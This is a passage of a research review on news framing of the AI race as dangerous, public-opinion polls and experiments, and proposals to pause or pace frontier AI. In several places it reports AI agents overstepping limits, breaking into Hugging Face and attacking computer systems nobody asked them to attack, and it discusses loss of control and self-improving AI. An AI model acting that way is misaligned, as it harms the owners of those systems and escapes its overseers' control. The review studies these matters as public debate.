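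The CSET data may contain a rough measure of the race-as-danger framing. The search terms for the "killer robots" frame included "existential risk" and "threat to humanity", so an article about an AI arms race that threatened humanity would have counted under both that frame and the competition frame. Few articles can have counted under both, because Imbrie and colleagues describe the overlap between frames as low, and the four frame totals add up to only 333 more than the number of articles. They do not publish the overlap between these two frames, and it would also include articles about an arms race in autonomous weapons.

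These figures are dated, since they end two years before ChatGPT and before Tegmark and Harris began using their phrases. The pattern of who appears in race stories may have lasted longer. AI companies made up 36% of the organisations mentioned in competition articles, while universities made up 5.5% and non-governmental organisations 2.1%. Trump was the person mentioned most. Journalists wrote mostly about the people running the race and seldom about the kind of people who later campaigned against it.

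Coverage of China shows a similar emphasis. Xie and Jiang (2025), in *Digital technology races between China and the US*, analysed 2,106 reports on Chinese digital technology that The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal published from 2016 to 2023. They found growing "techno-nationalism", meaning that the newspapers increasingly treated technology as a matter of national power. Their study partly fills the gap CSET left by omitting the Journal. But the reports cover all digital technology, including phone networks and online shopping, and a journalist can describe a national contest without thinking that either side ought to win.

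### Counting talk of danger

Other researchers have counted warnings about AI instead of mentions of a race. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles that 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites published in the six months before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. A program labelled every sentence that mentioned AI with the kinds of situation the sentence described, such as somebody making a statement or being at risk.

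The average number of articles across the 18 sites rose from 132 a month to 842, and the share with at least one label for danger, crime, weapons or deception rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. The number of such articles therefore rose from about 50 a month to about 377, so a regular reader saw far more talk of danger even though its share of the coverage grew only modestly.

The labels do not distinguish an AI that commits fraud from one that detects it, so two people read 400 of the sentences. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the older sentences and about two thirds of the newer ones. Much of the increase came from fraud, cheating and abuse. Vague threats that didn't explain what AI might do to whom also roughly doubled.

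The second half of the period includes the letter asking for a pause, Tegmark's "Don't Look Up" essay and Harris's interview on NBC, all from spring 2023. Ryazanov and colleagues did not record whether a writer blamed competition for the danger, so their figures cannot show how much of the new alarm came from these campaigns. They found that sentences about AI more often reported what somebody had said and mentioned leaders, which suggests the warnings appeared largely as quotations.

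Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, came closest to counting how often the news presented the race as the danger. They gathered articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, summarised the harms from AI that each article described, giving 36,793 harms from 12,385 articles. The model then sorted these using a Massachusetts Institute of Technology scheme of seven broad categories divided into narrower ones.

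One of the narrower categories, "competitive dynamics", is almost exactly Harris's "race to recklessness". It covers companies or states that develop AI so quickly to gain an advantage that they become more likely to release unsafe systems. The list of harms does not include falling behind China, so the scheme could separate the argument that the race is dangerous from the argument that it must be won.

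But Allaham and colleagues publish results only for the broad categories. Competitive dynamics falls under "socioeconomic and environmental harms", along with job losses, inequality, weak regulation and pollution. That category appeared in 37% of the American articles and 45% of the South African ones, but the figures don't show how many of those articles discussed a race. Loss of control is in a different category, along with ordinary unreliability, so an article that made Tegmark's whole argument might have had half of it counted in each.

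Extinction is easier to find in the news. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) has a separate category for existential risk, which includes human extinction and loss of control. Existential risk appeared in 7.24% (about 1,180) of 16,312 articles that reported harms from AI, drawn from 157 news sites in 27 countries. Those articles came from a larger set of 42,853 about AI, most of which described no harm, so existential risk appeared in about 2.8% of the full set.

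An article cannot say that the race will end in extinction without mentioning extinction, so the "suicide race" argument can have appeared in at most about 3% of that sample. The limit might be nearer 4%, because the researchers kept categories in which the model had found at least 70% of the examples that people had identified, and it could have missed the rest. The real figure was probably much lower, since many writers mention extinction without blaming a race. The limit does not apply to the "race to recklessness", which also covers less deadly harms.

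In the same sample, right-wing outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1% of their articles, compared with 6.8% for left-wing outlets. Allaham and colleagues noticed a similar difference in the American articles they read, where right-wing outlets discussing the safety of AI systems tended to write about extinction and loss of control, while left-wing outlets wrote about chatbots with weak safeguards. So the fear that Trump dismissed as a hoax in 2026 had not been a mainly left-wing subject a few years earlier.

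### Asking what a story is for

A word count does not show whether a writer mentions the race to support it or to warn against it. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) tried to get closer to this by asking two language models to state the moral of each of 8,924 articles about AI. Twelve English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East had published the articles between January 2022 and September 2024. The models then reduced each moral to a few keywords.

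North American articles were more likely than articles from elsewhere to have morals about risk, scepticism, greed and exploitation, and less likely to have morals about progress, cooperation or competitiveness. This is a little surprising, given how often American politicians talk about beating China, but the comparison is between regions, so American journalists may still have written often about winning.

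The caution also does not show that American journalists had accepted the case against the race. Piper and Pearman examined 4,000 articles that were not mainly about AI, and the North American ones were again more negative than the others. About 41% of these North American articles were negative, compared with 33% of the North American articles on AI. Before the researchers adjusted for this general negativity, North American AI articles were 15 percentage points more likely than others to have a cautionary moral. Afterwards the gap was 5 points.

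The method could probably separate the two stories about the race, because "stay ahead" and "stop before it is too late" are different morals. But the study grouped the keywords into caution and innovation, and a moral about caution might concern biased software or a careless lawyer instead of the race. Agreement between the two models on which keywords mattered most was also only moderate, so a researcher would want people to check the results before using them to tell the two stories apart.

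In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) drew on newspaper articles and tweets from 2018 to 2024 and 57 interviews with people who work in AI. They identify whether to slow AI down or speed it up as one of the main debates through which people make sense of the technology. This debate is close to the dispute about the race, but people can want to slow down to protect jobs or schools without worrying about competition. The researchers also describe an earlier set of four narratives in AI news: existential risk, accelerationism, immediate social harms and a balance of risks. The argument that competition causes the danger does not fit neatly into any of them.

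### Nine pieces, up close

Individual articles can show details that these counts leave out, such as whether a reporter or a guest makes the argument. The nine pieces below all touch on the danger of racing or the case for slowing down, so they show how news outlets present the idea but not how often they do. Five came up earlier: NBC's interview with Harris, *Nature*'s editorial on doomsday talk, and three pieces from TIME.

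The other four are from 2026. In The New Indian Express' *Mankind's fate at the hinge of history*, a columnist describes Tegmark's shift from cautious optimism to alarm. Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches* is a broadcast interview with Tegmark from 30 July, soon after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* is a news report from that autumn. Common Dreams also ran an opinion article in September.

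| Piece | Whose words carry the warning? | Is the danger of competition explained? | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **News reports and interviews** | | | |
| NBC, interview with Harris, 2023 | Harris's | Yes, by Harris | Rules from outside the companies, by implication |
| TIME, report on the race for AGI, after July 2025 | The magazine's own | Yes, partly through a role-playing game | More safety research, in its account of the game |
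| Democracy Now!, introduction to the Tegmark interview, July 2026 | Tegmark's and AI employees' | No | An international effort to set the pace |
| Common Dreams, news report, autumn 2026 | Mostly politicians' and AI experts' | It explains self-improving AI instead | A pause and a ban on superintelligence |
| **Opinion** | | | |
| TIME, essay by Tegmark, April 2023 | The essayist's own | Yes | A pause |
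| TIME, essay by Grace, May 2023 | The essayist's own | Yes | Going more slowly |
| *Nature*, editorial, June 2023 | The journal's own | Yes, as a result of doomsday talk | Attention to present harms |
| The New Indian Express, column, March 2026 | Tegmark's, reported by the columnist | Briefly | A pause and regulation |
| Common Dreams, opinion, September 2026 | Tegmark's and other experts', with the columnist agreeing | It explains loss of control instead | A halt ordered by government |

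The fullest explanations come from people who were already making the argument. Tegmark and Grace wrote their own essays, and Harris had time on television to explain why one company's release made the others hurry. Among the news reports, only TIME's warns in the magazine's own voice that the winner might be a rogue AI. But TIME also published both essays, so it may be unusually interested in the subject.

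The meaning of Tegmark's "suicide race" also shifts in news coverage. The columnist in The New Indian Express introduces it as competition between technology companies, in which the incentive to be first outweighs the need to be safe. That fairly describes one of his worries, but it is closer to Harris's race to recklessness. Tegmark's more distinctive point was that in a race between countries, the winner loses too. A reader who learns the phrase from the column could reasonably conclude that the answer is to make sure the careful company wins.

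The September opinion article at Common Dreams has a similar gap. The writer promises to explain why the people building AI are alarmed, and describes AI that helps build better AI, training by reward, and software agents that act on their own. These help explain why a system might escape control, but not why companies that know this keep going, which an account of the race has to explain.

The *Nature* editorial belongs in the table for a different reason. It expressed concern about competition but blamed warnings about an all-powerful machine for encouraging it. Counting every article that presents the race as harmful would therefore put Tegmark and some of his critics in the same column.

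### Autumn 2026

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon's warning about extinction and Amodei's call to slow down became leading news. Cook claimed in his blog post *Super-intelligent AI won't kill us* that such warnings had tended to have little impact on the media until that month.

He is partly right. Ryazanov and colleagues found that news sites were already publishing far more about the dangers of AI in spring 2023. But extinction had remained a small part of the coverage, and the people warning about it had mostly been academics and campaigners. Ryazanov and colleagues cite research on thirty years of American and British news, in which ten scholars received 70% of the space given to AI scholars and journalists favoured industry experts over university ones. By September the warnings were coming from the heads of leading AI companies, whom journalists already quoted constantly.

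That probably explains much of the attention, and it also made the story easy to report as a quarrel between powerful people. Democracy Now! had presented it this way in July, when its presenters played a clip of Trump and then described a letter from more than 1,100 scientists and senior employees at AI companies. Trump said he did not want to restrict the companies and come second to China, because "whoever wins with AI is going to win". The letter asked the American government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace" the most advanced AI. The introduction showed that the two sides disagreed about speed but did not explain how competition might make AI dangerous.

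Some journalists went beyond quotation. ABC News and AsiaOne both ran the headline "Trump downplays the need to check AI development", which implies that the need exists. Two days before Amodei's essay, Bangor Daily News' *Nobody wins the race to superintelligence* (2026) stated the central claim in its headline without attribution, though on an opinion page.

The Common Dreams news report goes further than most. Its headline presents the AI race as something to halt, and its reporter refers to "breakneck development" and a possibly existential threat. The report covers a warning from Alexandr Wang, now head of AI at Meta, that people could lose control of AI that improves itself. Wang wanted the whole industry to change course and to question the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable. Representative Yassamin Ansari responded by demanding a pause and a ban. But the reporter leaves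 the diagnosis to the people quoted, and Common Dreams publishes progressive opinion alongside its news, so its wording is a poor guide to how larger newsrooms covered the issue.

The evidence suggests that the call to slow down had reached mainstream news by autumn 2026. The argument that competition causes the danger had reached it too, but mostly in quotations, interviews and opinion pages. TIME had made the argument in its own voice before September, but it is unknown whether many other large news organisations followed. The examples are few, and several come from small or openly political outlets, so a proper count could easily change this judgement.

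### How to count it

The easiest first step would be to count how many of the 36,793 harms in Allaham and colleagues' data fall under "competitive dynamics". That would show how often news coverage in six countries connected a race with unsafe AI before November 2024. The count would leave out paywalled newspapers, which the researchers could not collect, and would not show whether the writer or a guest had made the connection.

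For that, people would have to read a sample of articles and answer the same questions about each passage on the race:

1. Who is racing: companies, countries or both?
2. What is the danger: that a rival wins, or that the race itself does harm?
3. Who says so: the reporter, somebody the reporter quotes, or an opinion writer?
4. Does the passage explain why a competitor who sees the danger keeps going?
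5. Does it mention anything that could be done?

Trump's "whoever wins AI wins" and TIME's line about rogue AI would both be classified as describing a race between countries. Trump's line is a quotation and the danger in it is a rival's victory, while TIME's is in the reporter's own voice and concerns harm from the race itself. A search for the word "race" would not show these differences.

Software could find candidate articles for people to read, but its own count would be unreliable because the framing is rare. Suppose 1% of AI articles contain it, and a program finds 90% of those but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. In 10,000 articles, it would flag 90 correctly and 198 by mistake, so more than two thirds of the flagged articles would not contain the framing. People could remove the errors by reading the 288 flagged articles instead of all 10,000.

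A researcher could test whether September 2026 made a difference by comparing articles from before and after it. If the framing doubled from 1% to 2% of AI coverage, about 2,300 articles from each period would give an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. The researcher would have to exclude press releases, which CSET did not do, and count news and opinion separately.

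An article that several outlets reprint should count once in a study of how journalists explain the race, but in a study of how many people came across the explanation, it should count each time it ran, weighted by the outlet's audience. The story about Trump that ABC News and AsiaOne both ran may be one such article.

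## What audiences take from the framings

People who hear that the AI race is itself the danger might want rules that slow everyone down, decide that their own country had better win, or conclude that nobody can stop the race. Pollsters have learned a good deal about support for rules and for winning, but much less about resignation. Most experiments on how people react to warnings have tested messages about AI in general that don't mention a race.

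### An experiment about an arms race

In GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of their 2019 report on American attitudes to AI, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe describe an experiment on arms-race messages. They told every participant that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some participants then read one of three short news articles, assigned at random:

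- An official of the National Security Council wanted the United States to invest heavily and stay ahead of China.
- Elon Musk warned that the arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.
- The physicist Stephen Hawking was quoted on using AI for the good of all people, alongside the same warning about war.

Everyone then responded to two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

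On average, participants agreed weakly with both statements, and only the Musk article clearly changed their answers. It reduced agreement with military investment. GovAI reports the drop as 27% but does not state the scale beside the figure. A drop of 0.27 points on an agreement scale would be much smaller than a loss of 27 supporters in every hundred, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

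The Musk article did not noticeably increase support for cooperation, but it seems to have made readers more likely to see cooperation and more military investment as alternatives. Across the whole sample, support for one was almost uncorrelated with support for the other (−0.05), and 29% of those who wanted cooperation also wanted more military investment. Someone who wants people to oppose the race may therefore have to explain that arming and cooperating conflict, because many people do not assume it.

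This is the most relevant experiment, but it is weak support for the suicide race argument. The articles described the danger of war, and none mentioned losing control of AI. The Hawking article described the same danger as the Musk article and had no clear effect, so the difference may have come from the speaker, the wording or chance. Testing three articles against two statements makes six comparisons. Even if no article had any effect, six independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one apparent effect about 26% of the time, unless the researchers adjusted for the number of tests. Musk also runs an AI company now, so the same words from him might have a different effect today.

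The experiment also does not test Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's worry that telling people there is a race helps to start one. Even the participants who read no article had already heard that a race was beginning, so there was no comparison group that had not been told this.

### Warnings about AI in general

Longer messages can change opinions about AI quite a lot. In May 2024, researchers ran a survey experiment on 3,165 Americans, some of whom read a mock news article of about 400 words. One version described AI's benefits for jobs, health care, public safety and education, and the other described its risks. The risks article lowered people's expectations of AI by 0.80 points on a seven-point scale, compared with people who read only a definition. But it raised the importance they gave to federal regulation by only 0.21 points. The benefits article did not reduce the desire for regulation.

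So alarm only partly turned into demand for rules, perhaps because many people already wanted them. In an earlier experiment, a single sentence warning that AI could "spell the end of humanity" lowered support for developing it only from 58% to 55%. A phrase like "suicide race", quoted in a news report without the reasoning behind it, would probably have a similarly small effect.

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, reports four informal polls of about 570 people in total, 500 of them in the main one. Participants estimated how likely it was that very advanced AI would drive humanity extinct or disempower it, saw one of eleven arguments, and then estimated again. The argument about competition was among the weakest at raising people's estimates.

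The wording may explain this. In *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, the argument is close to Scott Alexander's Moloch without the stories: competition can produce results that nobody wants, and AI will make the relevant competitions more intense. There is no mention of companies or countries. The polls were also very noisy. In the main one, 65% of people did not change their estimate, and readers rated a control, which merely predicted that AI would contribute to music production, the third most compelling of the eleven "arguments". With about 45 readers for each argument, the ranking is weak evidence of how Max Tegmark's or Tristan Harris's fuller explanations would do.

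Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, compared themes that campaigners might use. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans sets of four short messages, drawn from eighteen, and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about extinction did worst. The other themes were inequality, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. The study did not include competition as a theme.

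This method only ranks messages against one another, so the extinction messages may still have persuaded people, just less than the ones about children. The researchers are themselves worried about extinction from AI, which makes it less likely that they were looking for this result. They think people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and respond most to dangers they can connect with their own lives, but the test did not check these explanations. If the explanations are right, Harris's "race to recklessness", which starts with chatbots and teenagers, should persuade more people than Tegmark's suicide race, though the test did not compare the two.

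Audiences may find extinction less abstract after hearing about a real incident. Engagious, an American research firm, ran two rounds of focus groups in the summer of 2026, in which conservatives and liberals used dials to rate messages as they heard them. According to its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), messages in the first round cited warnings from Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, the firm replaced the executives' warnings with an account of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Afterwards conservatives were grudgingly willing to accept government regulation, though they preferred specific measures, such as a compulsory "kill switch", to "more regulation" in general.

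Engagious credits the incident with the change. But Engagious had also rewritten other parts of the script, and the second script included an open admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, so the comparison does not show what caused the change. Focus groups are also too small to show how common a view is.

They are better at showing how people reason. Some of the conservative men worried that if the United States regulated itself, nothing would make China do the same, an objection Trump's advisers also raise. But most of these men supported a binding international agreement. Their fear of China was a reason to want more rules, including ones that bind China.

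### How the question changes the answer

RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) and Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) both asked how important it is for the United States to lead in AI, but neither asked what people would give up for it. Change Research and the AI Policy Institute did ask people to make such a choice. Change Research's results appear in Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026). The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution, gave its results to TIME.

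| Poll | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, spring 2025, 2,000 Americans | How important is it that the United States leads in AI, from 0 to 10? | 72% said 6 or more |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026, 3,488 adults | How important is it that the United States leads in developing AI? | 43% said extremely or very, 34% somewhat, 22% not too or not at all |
| AI Policy Institute in TIME, June 2024, 1,040 Americans | Should the United States use its lead to enforce safety limits on every country, or race for a decisive advantage over China? | 50% chose limits, 23% chose racing |
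| Change Research in Swartz, April 2026, 2,702 registered voters | Would you want stricter rules even if China might take the lead? | A majority said yes |

The RAND and Pew polls roughly agree, since Pew's 43% rises to 77% when "somewhat important" answers are included, close to RAND's 72%. A politician could cite the 72% to suggest that Americans are eager to race, or the 43% to suggest that they are only moderately interested. RAND concluded that the public appears to agree that winning should be a top national priority. The answers don't fully support that conclusion, because a person can rate American leadership 10 out of 10 and rate safety just as highly.

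When Change Research surveyed 2,299 voters in March 2025, a majority wanted to keep the American lead and slow China down. A majority also wanted stricter rules at home, even if these made American companies less competitive. Swartz, who works for the firm, concludes that voters want both the lead and safety, but that most choose safety when they have to pick one. In the April 2026 survey, even Republicans were more likely to want regulation than to oppose it.

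The trade-off questions also have weaknesses. Change Research asked about "potentially" losing the lead, which sounds less frightening than living under a rival with a decisive advantage. The AI Policy Institute did mention a decisive advantage, and only 23% chose to race for it. But people who chose the other answer wanted the United States to keep its lead and use it to restrain everybody, which is closer to Amodei's idea of leading carefully than to Tegmark's view. The institute also offered a choice between going "as fast as possible" and a "careful controlled approach" that would keep dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries. Three quarters of both Democrats and Republicans chose the careful approach, but the wording made the other option hard to choose.

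People also give these answers without a clear idea of who is ahead. In the Pew survey, 36% thought China was more advanced in AI, 12% thought the United States was, and a third were not sure. Trump often says that America leads, but few Americans seem to believe it. Voters who think China is already ahead see no American lead to protect, which may make them more willing to accept stricter rules or more receptive to calls to catch up. Pew's questions do not distinguish between these reactions.

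Support for leadership is also uneven. Pew found that 54% of Republicans called it extremely or very important, compared with 34% of Democrats. Among people aged 65 or over, 56% did, compared with 26% of those under 30. A message about the danger of racing therefore faces more resistance among older people and Republicans. The responses of conservative men in the focus groups suggest that a treaty that also restrains China might appeal to some of them more than a purely American law.

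### Beyond the United States

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used a method that makes it harder for respondents to support everything at once. In December 2025, 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States compared pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal put either innovation or safety first, gave power to either governments or companies, and applied either nationally or internationally. The researchers varied these features at random and measured how much each one affected people's choices.

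People chose proposals that put safety first about 56% of the time and proposals that put innovation first about 44% of the time, a difference of 12 percentage points. The preference for safety held for AI in the workplace, in policing and in war. In China the difference was too small to be statistically reliable (*p* = 0.072). But respondents were choosing between safety and innovation, and someone who would give up some innovation for safety might not give up a lead over an enemy.

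Other results from the same experiment are less encouraging for anyone who hopes public pressure will produce a treaty. The United States and China are the two countries whose agreement matters most, but Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, and Chinese respondents preferred national ones. People in the other five countries preferred international rules. Even the less popular options received ratings above the middle of the scale, so these results don't show opposition to international rules.

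Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, asked 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, China's two most prestigious, about the risks of AI. About 61% disagreed that AI would be developed safely without US-China cooperation. But only 35% supported a six-month worldwide pause on large systems, while 43% opposed it. Only 17% worried that AI could eventually threaten humanity. Many of these students apparently thought rivalry made AI less safe but did not think anyone should stop building it.

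The Chinese government also favours cooperation, and the students had to give their WeChat IDs to be paid, so some may have given the answers they thought were expected. Corvino and Li acknowledge this problem. It is less serious for the question about a pause, on which the students were divided.

### Do people give up?

People who are fatalistic about AI may believe that nobody can slow it down, or that somebody could but nothing they do themselves would help. The first belief might lead a person to support racing, because if the race can't be stopped, it seems better to win it. The second is more likely to discourage a person from acting at all. Polls about regulation don't measure either belief, because a voter can want stricter rules without expecting to get them. Some of the liberals in the Engagious focus groups seemed to be in this position. They liked the proposed rules but feared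 that companies would ignore them or that the government would enforce them badly, and one woman asked who was regulating the regulators.

None of these polls and experiments tested whether hearing the race described as the danger changes people's beliefs about whether AI can be slowed or whether their own actions matter. The claims that the Moloch framing makes people despair and that "suicide race" makes them act are therefore both guesses.

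There are some hints about the first belief. When GovAI asked Americans how likely the United States and China were to cooperate on different problems, the average answers ran from 40% for preventing intrusive surveillance to 48% for making sure AI systems share human values, so they were uncertain but thought cooperation was possible. Answers were much gloomier in *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, a pilot experiment with 42 people from a chat channel linked to LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is a common subject. The control group gave only a 13% chance that the two countries would reliably pause AI development at any time in the next hundred years.

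The other half of that group first imagined being an American president whose advisers wanted to attack China because its AI had begun to improve itself rapidly. They put the chance of a pause at 19%, and gave higher figures for three other kinds of cooperation too. About eight of them also authorised the attack. Perhaps a vivid story about the race makes some people more hopeful about diplomacy and others more willing to go to war, but the sample is too small to confirm this. The low starting figure might mean that knowing the argument well makes people pessimistic, that pessimists join such channels, or that a pause really is unlikely.

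Daniel Colson, who directed the AI Policy Institute, told TIME in 2024 that "stopping AI development is not seen as an option". He was interpreting his polls, which had not asked the question directly. Earlier polling by his group found that 82% of Americans preferred to slow AI development and 8% to speed it up. If both Colson and his polls are right, people can think AI is unstoppable and still want it slowed down.

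The second belief, that one's own actions are useless, appears mostly in interviews. Trippenbach and colleagues report that people surveyed in five countries described technological change as something that happened to them. Participants in their focus groups cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the subject with politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. This is more a sense of private responsibility than despair, but it keeps people out of politics in much the same way. Talk of a race could strengthen it, since the main actors in a race are a few executives and two governments.

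Psychologists have long suspected that frightening messages work badly unless they also give people something to do. An Oxford master's student tested a version of this idea with 1,200 Americans, using articles about catastrophic risk from AI. One group read only about the dangers, another read a hopeful article about efforts to reduce them, a third read a mixture, and a control group read none of these.

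The frightening article did most to raise people's estimates of the risk and their support for a six-month pause. Among its readers, 9% chose the highest rating for the risk to humanity, compared with 2% of the control group. All three articles increased support for a federal regulator, with no significant difference between them, and people who thought regulation would be effective were more likely to support it. Readers of the frightening and hopeful articles were somewhat more likely than the control group to say they would look for more information and talk to others about the risks.

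So fear without a remedy did not make people give up, at least in what they said straight afterwards. The student warned that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses. It also used only one article for each emotion, so other differences between the articles may explain some of the results. A message about the race might also affect people differently. Readers told that a technology is dangerous can easily think "then regulate it" for themselves, but an article about Moloch explains why the obvious remedies fail, so it may take away that answer. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a guide for campaigners, advises them to move away from stories about "inevitable harms" and explain how people can design AI differently. That advice fits this concern, although the guide is mainly about bias and the public good.

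At least one very alarmed audience did not give up on the problem. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of 89 people who attended a discussion of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at Harvard in March 2026. Afterwards, their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment was 70%, and 96% thought reducing the risk should be a global priority. But people who attend such a discussion are unusually interested in the subject, and agreeing that something should be a priority requires no action.

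A better test would record what people do. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) did this in an experiment on AI and jobs with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, recording signatures on real petitions as well as opinions. Researchers could adapt the method to the AI race by giving each person one of four articles: one about AI that does not mention a race, one about a race that must be won, one about a race that endangers everyone, and one that adds a remedy to the third. Detecting a rise from 50% to 55% in any belief would take about 1,560 people per group, or roughly 6,300 in total, well below the size of that experiment.

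The clearest case of fatalism about slowing AI comes from the United States Senate. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses the Senate's 2023 and 2024 hearings on AI, in which industry witnesses often described AI development as unavoidable. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, thought that superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, but dismissed a pause, saying "I don't think it's going to happen". The paper concludes that his belief in inevitability kept him from considering laws to slow AI.

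Blumenthal may simply have been making a shrewd political judgement, and no pause happened. But senators, unlike voters, are among the people who could make a pause happen. If enough of them think as Blumenthal did, there won't be one, whatever the public wants.

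## Pausing and pacing as ways out

Senator Blumenthal thought a pause would not happen, and he had some evidence. The Future of Life Institute had published an open letter in March 2023 asking for one, and no leading company agreed. By late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had held back some of their own work, and their chief executives were asking for limits on the whole industry, though not for a halt.

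### The six-month pause

The 2023 letter called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers. The letter called for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outsiders would audit. Other AI research could continue.

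The signers included Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Elon Musk. By September more than 30,000 people had signed. Musk had announced his own AI company, xAI, in July.

That September, Max Tegmark told the Guardian that many executives had privately wanted a pause but were trapped in a "race to the bottom" against one another. He thought the letter had still done some good by making it acceptable to worry about AI in public.

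Tegmark's explanation is only partly convincing. An executive afraid of stopping alone could have publicly promised to stop if the others did. That was all the signatories had asked for, and the executive would not have had to stop if the others refused. Perhaps the executives wanted a pause less than they told Tegmark, or feared that a rival would agree and then cheat.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) gives another reason against the 2023 proposal. He writes that it "made little sense" because laboratories would have had nothing useful to do with the time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent, and he compares studying them for alignment to studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thinks current models are so informative that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He is probably right that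 researchers learn more from stronger models. But the signatories also wanted auditors and shared protocols, neither of which required a powerful model to study. Amodei himself now wants Congress to require outside audits.

### Why promises to pause give way

A company can also promise to pause if its systems become too dangerous for its safeguards. Anthropic made this promise in its scaling policy and dropped it in February 2026. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

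Such a promise is easy to make while dangerous systems are years away, but keeping it becomes expensive once the company has something very capable to sell and its rivals have nearly the same thing. By then, nobody outside the company can enforce it. If every company adopted Anthropic's new condition and paused only when it was well ahead, nobody would pause in a close race. Amodei says that the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", in a passage quoted by The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.

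In June 2026 the Anthropic Institute, which is part of Anthropic, raised the possibility of a coordinated and verified pause. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, the company reasons that a laboratory stopping alone would fall behind without making the world much safer, so well-resourced laboratories in several countries would have to stop on the same terms.

That reasoning assumes that one company's restraint has little effect on the others, but Anthropic's strategy depends on such an effect. The company tries to start a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy its responsible practices (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). When recruits tell Amodei they chose Anthropic because of a good practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

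Amodei's race to the top may well work for publishing safety research, which rivals can easily copy. But a company that copied a pause to win recruits could lose its place in the race to superintelligence. Amodei also admits that his strategy works best when Anthropic leads, and that leading speeds up the whole field. The blogger thezvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into the race to superintelligence as well as the race to the top.

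### From pausing to pacing

The July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" was addressed to the American government, so employees of AI companies could ask for a slower pace without asking their own companies to fall behind.

"Pacing" is a weaker demand than "pausing". In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi quotes Daniel Eth, a writer on AI safety, who compares pausing to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour, at least until somebody can turn the engine off. By thezvi's account, most signatories want AI to advance at least as fast as their opponents do, and object only to the far greater speed that AI might reach by improving itself.

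People disagree about how much to slow down. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit whose researchers wrote *AI 2027*, proposed that same month delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Amodei spoke in September of gaining a year or two.

He gave two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down. AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement), and progress had become drastically faster since about the summer. That summer, AI agents from more than one company had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments.

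Sam Altman agreed within hours and promised that OpenAI would take the first step too. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had signed the July letter, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards.

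On 30 November Amodei published the second essay, which turns his plan into an outline for a law. The law would cover only companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists its five principles and the steps Anthropic has already taken, which Amodei describes as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic was doing by 30 November |
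|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment before a company trains a frontier model or uses it internally, as well as before release | Publishing risk reports |
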